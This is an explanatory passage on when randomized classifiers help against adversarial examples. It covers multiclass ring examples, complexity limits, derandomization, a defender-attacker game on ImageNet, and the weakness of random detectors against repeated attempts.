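Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, found that the two-class result does not hold with more classes. For example, suppose five equally likely points form a ring, each with a different label, and an attacker can move any two neighbours to the same place, but no three points. A fixed classifier can give each such place only one label, so it can protect only one of any two neighbours. At most two of the five points are then safe, and the lowest possible risk is 3/5. A random classifier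 can give each of the two labels half the time, which protects each point with probability 1/2 and reduces the risk to 1/2.

The advantage of randomizing can be much larger. If there are K classes with one point each, and an attacker can move any two points to the same place but never three, a fixed classifier protects one point in K while a random one protects half. The difference approaches 1/2 as K grows. With two classes, this conflict cannot arise, and the difference is always zero.

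These examples are deliberately extreme. The researchers give necessary conditions for an advantage but no simple test for whether one exists on a given dataset. Even deciding whether the advantage reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so no known method does this quickly in all cases. Under the common rule that limits the change to each pixel, some of the conflicts that make randomisation useful can't occur, including the one in the K-class example, but rings of five still can. The theory also assumes that the defender can find the best classifier of any form, which no training method guarantees.

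Some defences add random noise to each input before classifying it. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general way to turn such a classifier into a deterministic one with about the same performance, so a defender who uses randomness to build a classifier may not need it when the classifier is in use.

### Secrecy and repeated attempts

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the defender randomizes between deploying a model protected against adversarial examples and an unprotected one, while the attacker chooses a substitute model on which to develop attacks. In the mixed equilibrium on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the defender used the unprotected model 21.53% of the time, and attacks lowered accuracy by 36.07%. In some experiments, an attacker who learned only whether the deployed model was protected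 could do more damage. The size of the effect varied, however, and when the attacker also chose the method of attack, this knowledge changed the payoff on ImageNet by only 0.18%.

Like the thief who sees the day's threshold, the attacker does damage by learning the outcome of the random choice, not by knowing its probabilities.

A random classifier is also weaker against an attacker who can keep trying. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention this threat model in their 2023 paper but study average error. Suppose the upload thief needs only one upload to pass, and an inspection blocks the upload but has no other consequences. Against the optimal random detector, two attempts at 10 GB succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7² = 51%, for an expected payoff of 5.1. Five attempts raise the expected payoff to 8.3. The fixed 10 GB threshold still limits the thief to 5. The advantage of randomising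 therefore depends on what happens after an inspection, and a defender who can't trace a blocked upload to its sender may do better with a fixed threshold.
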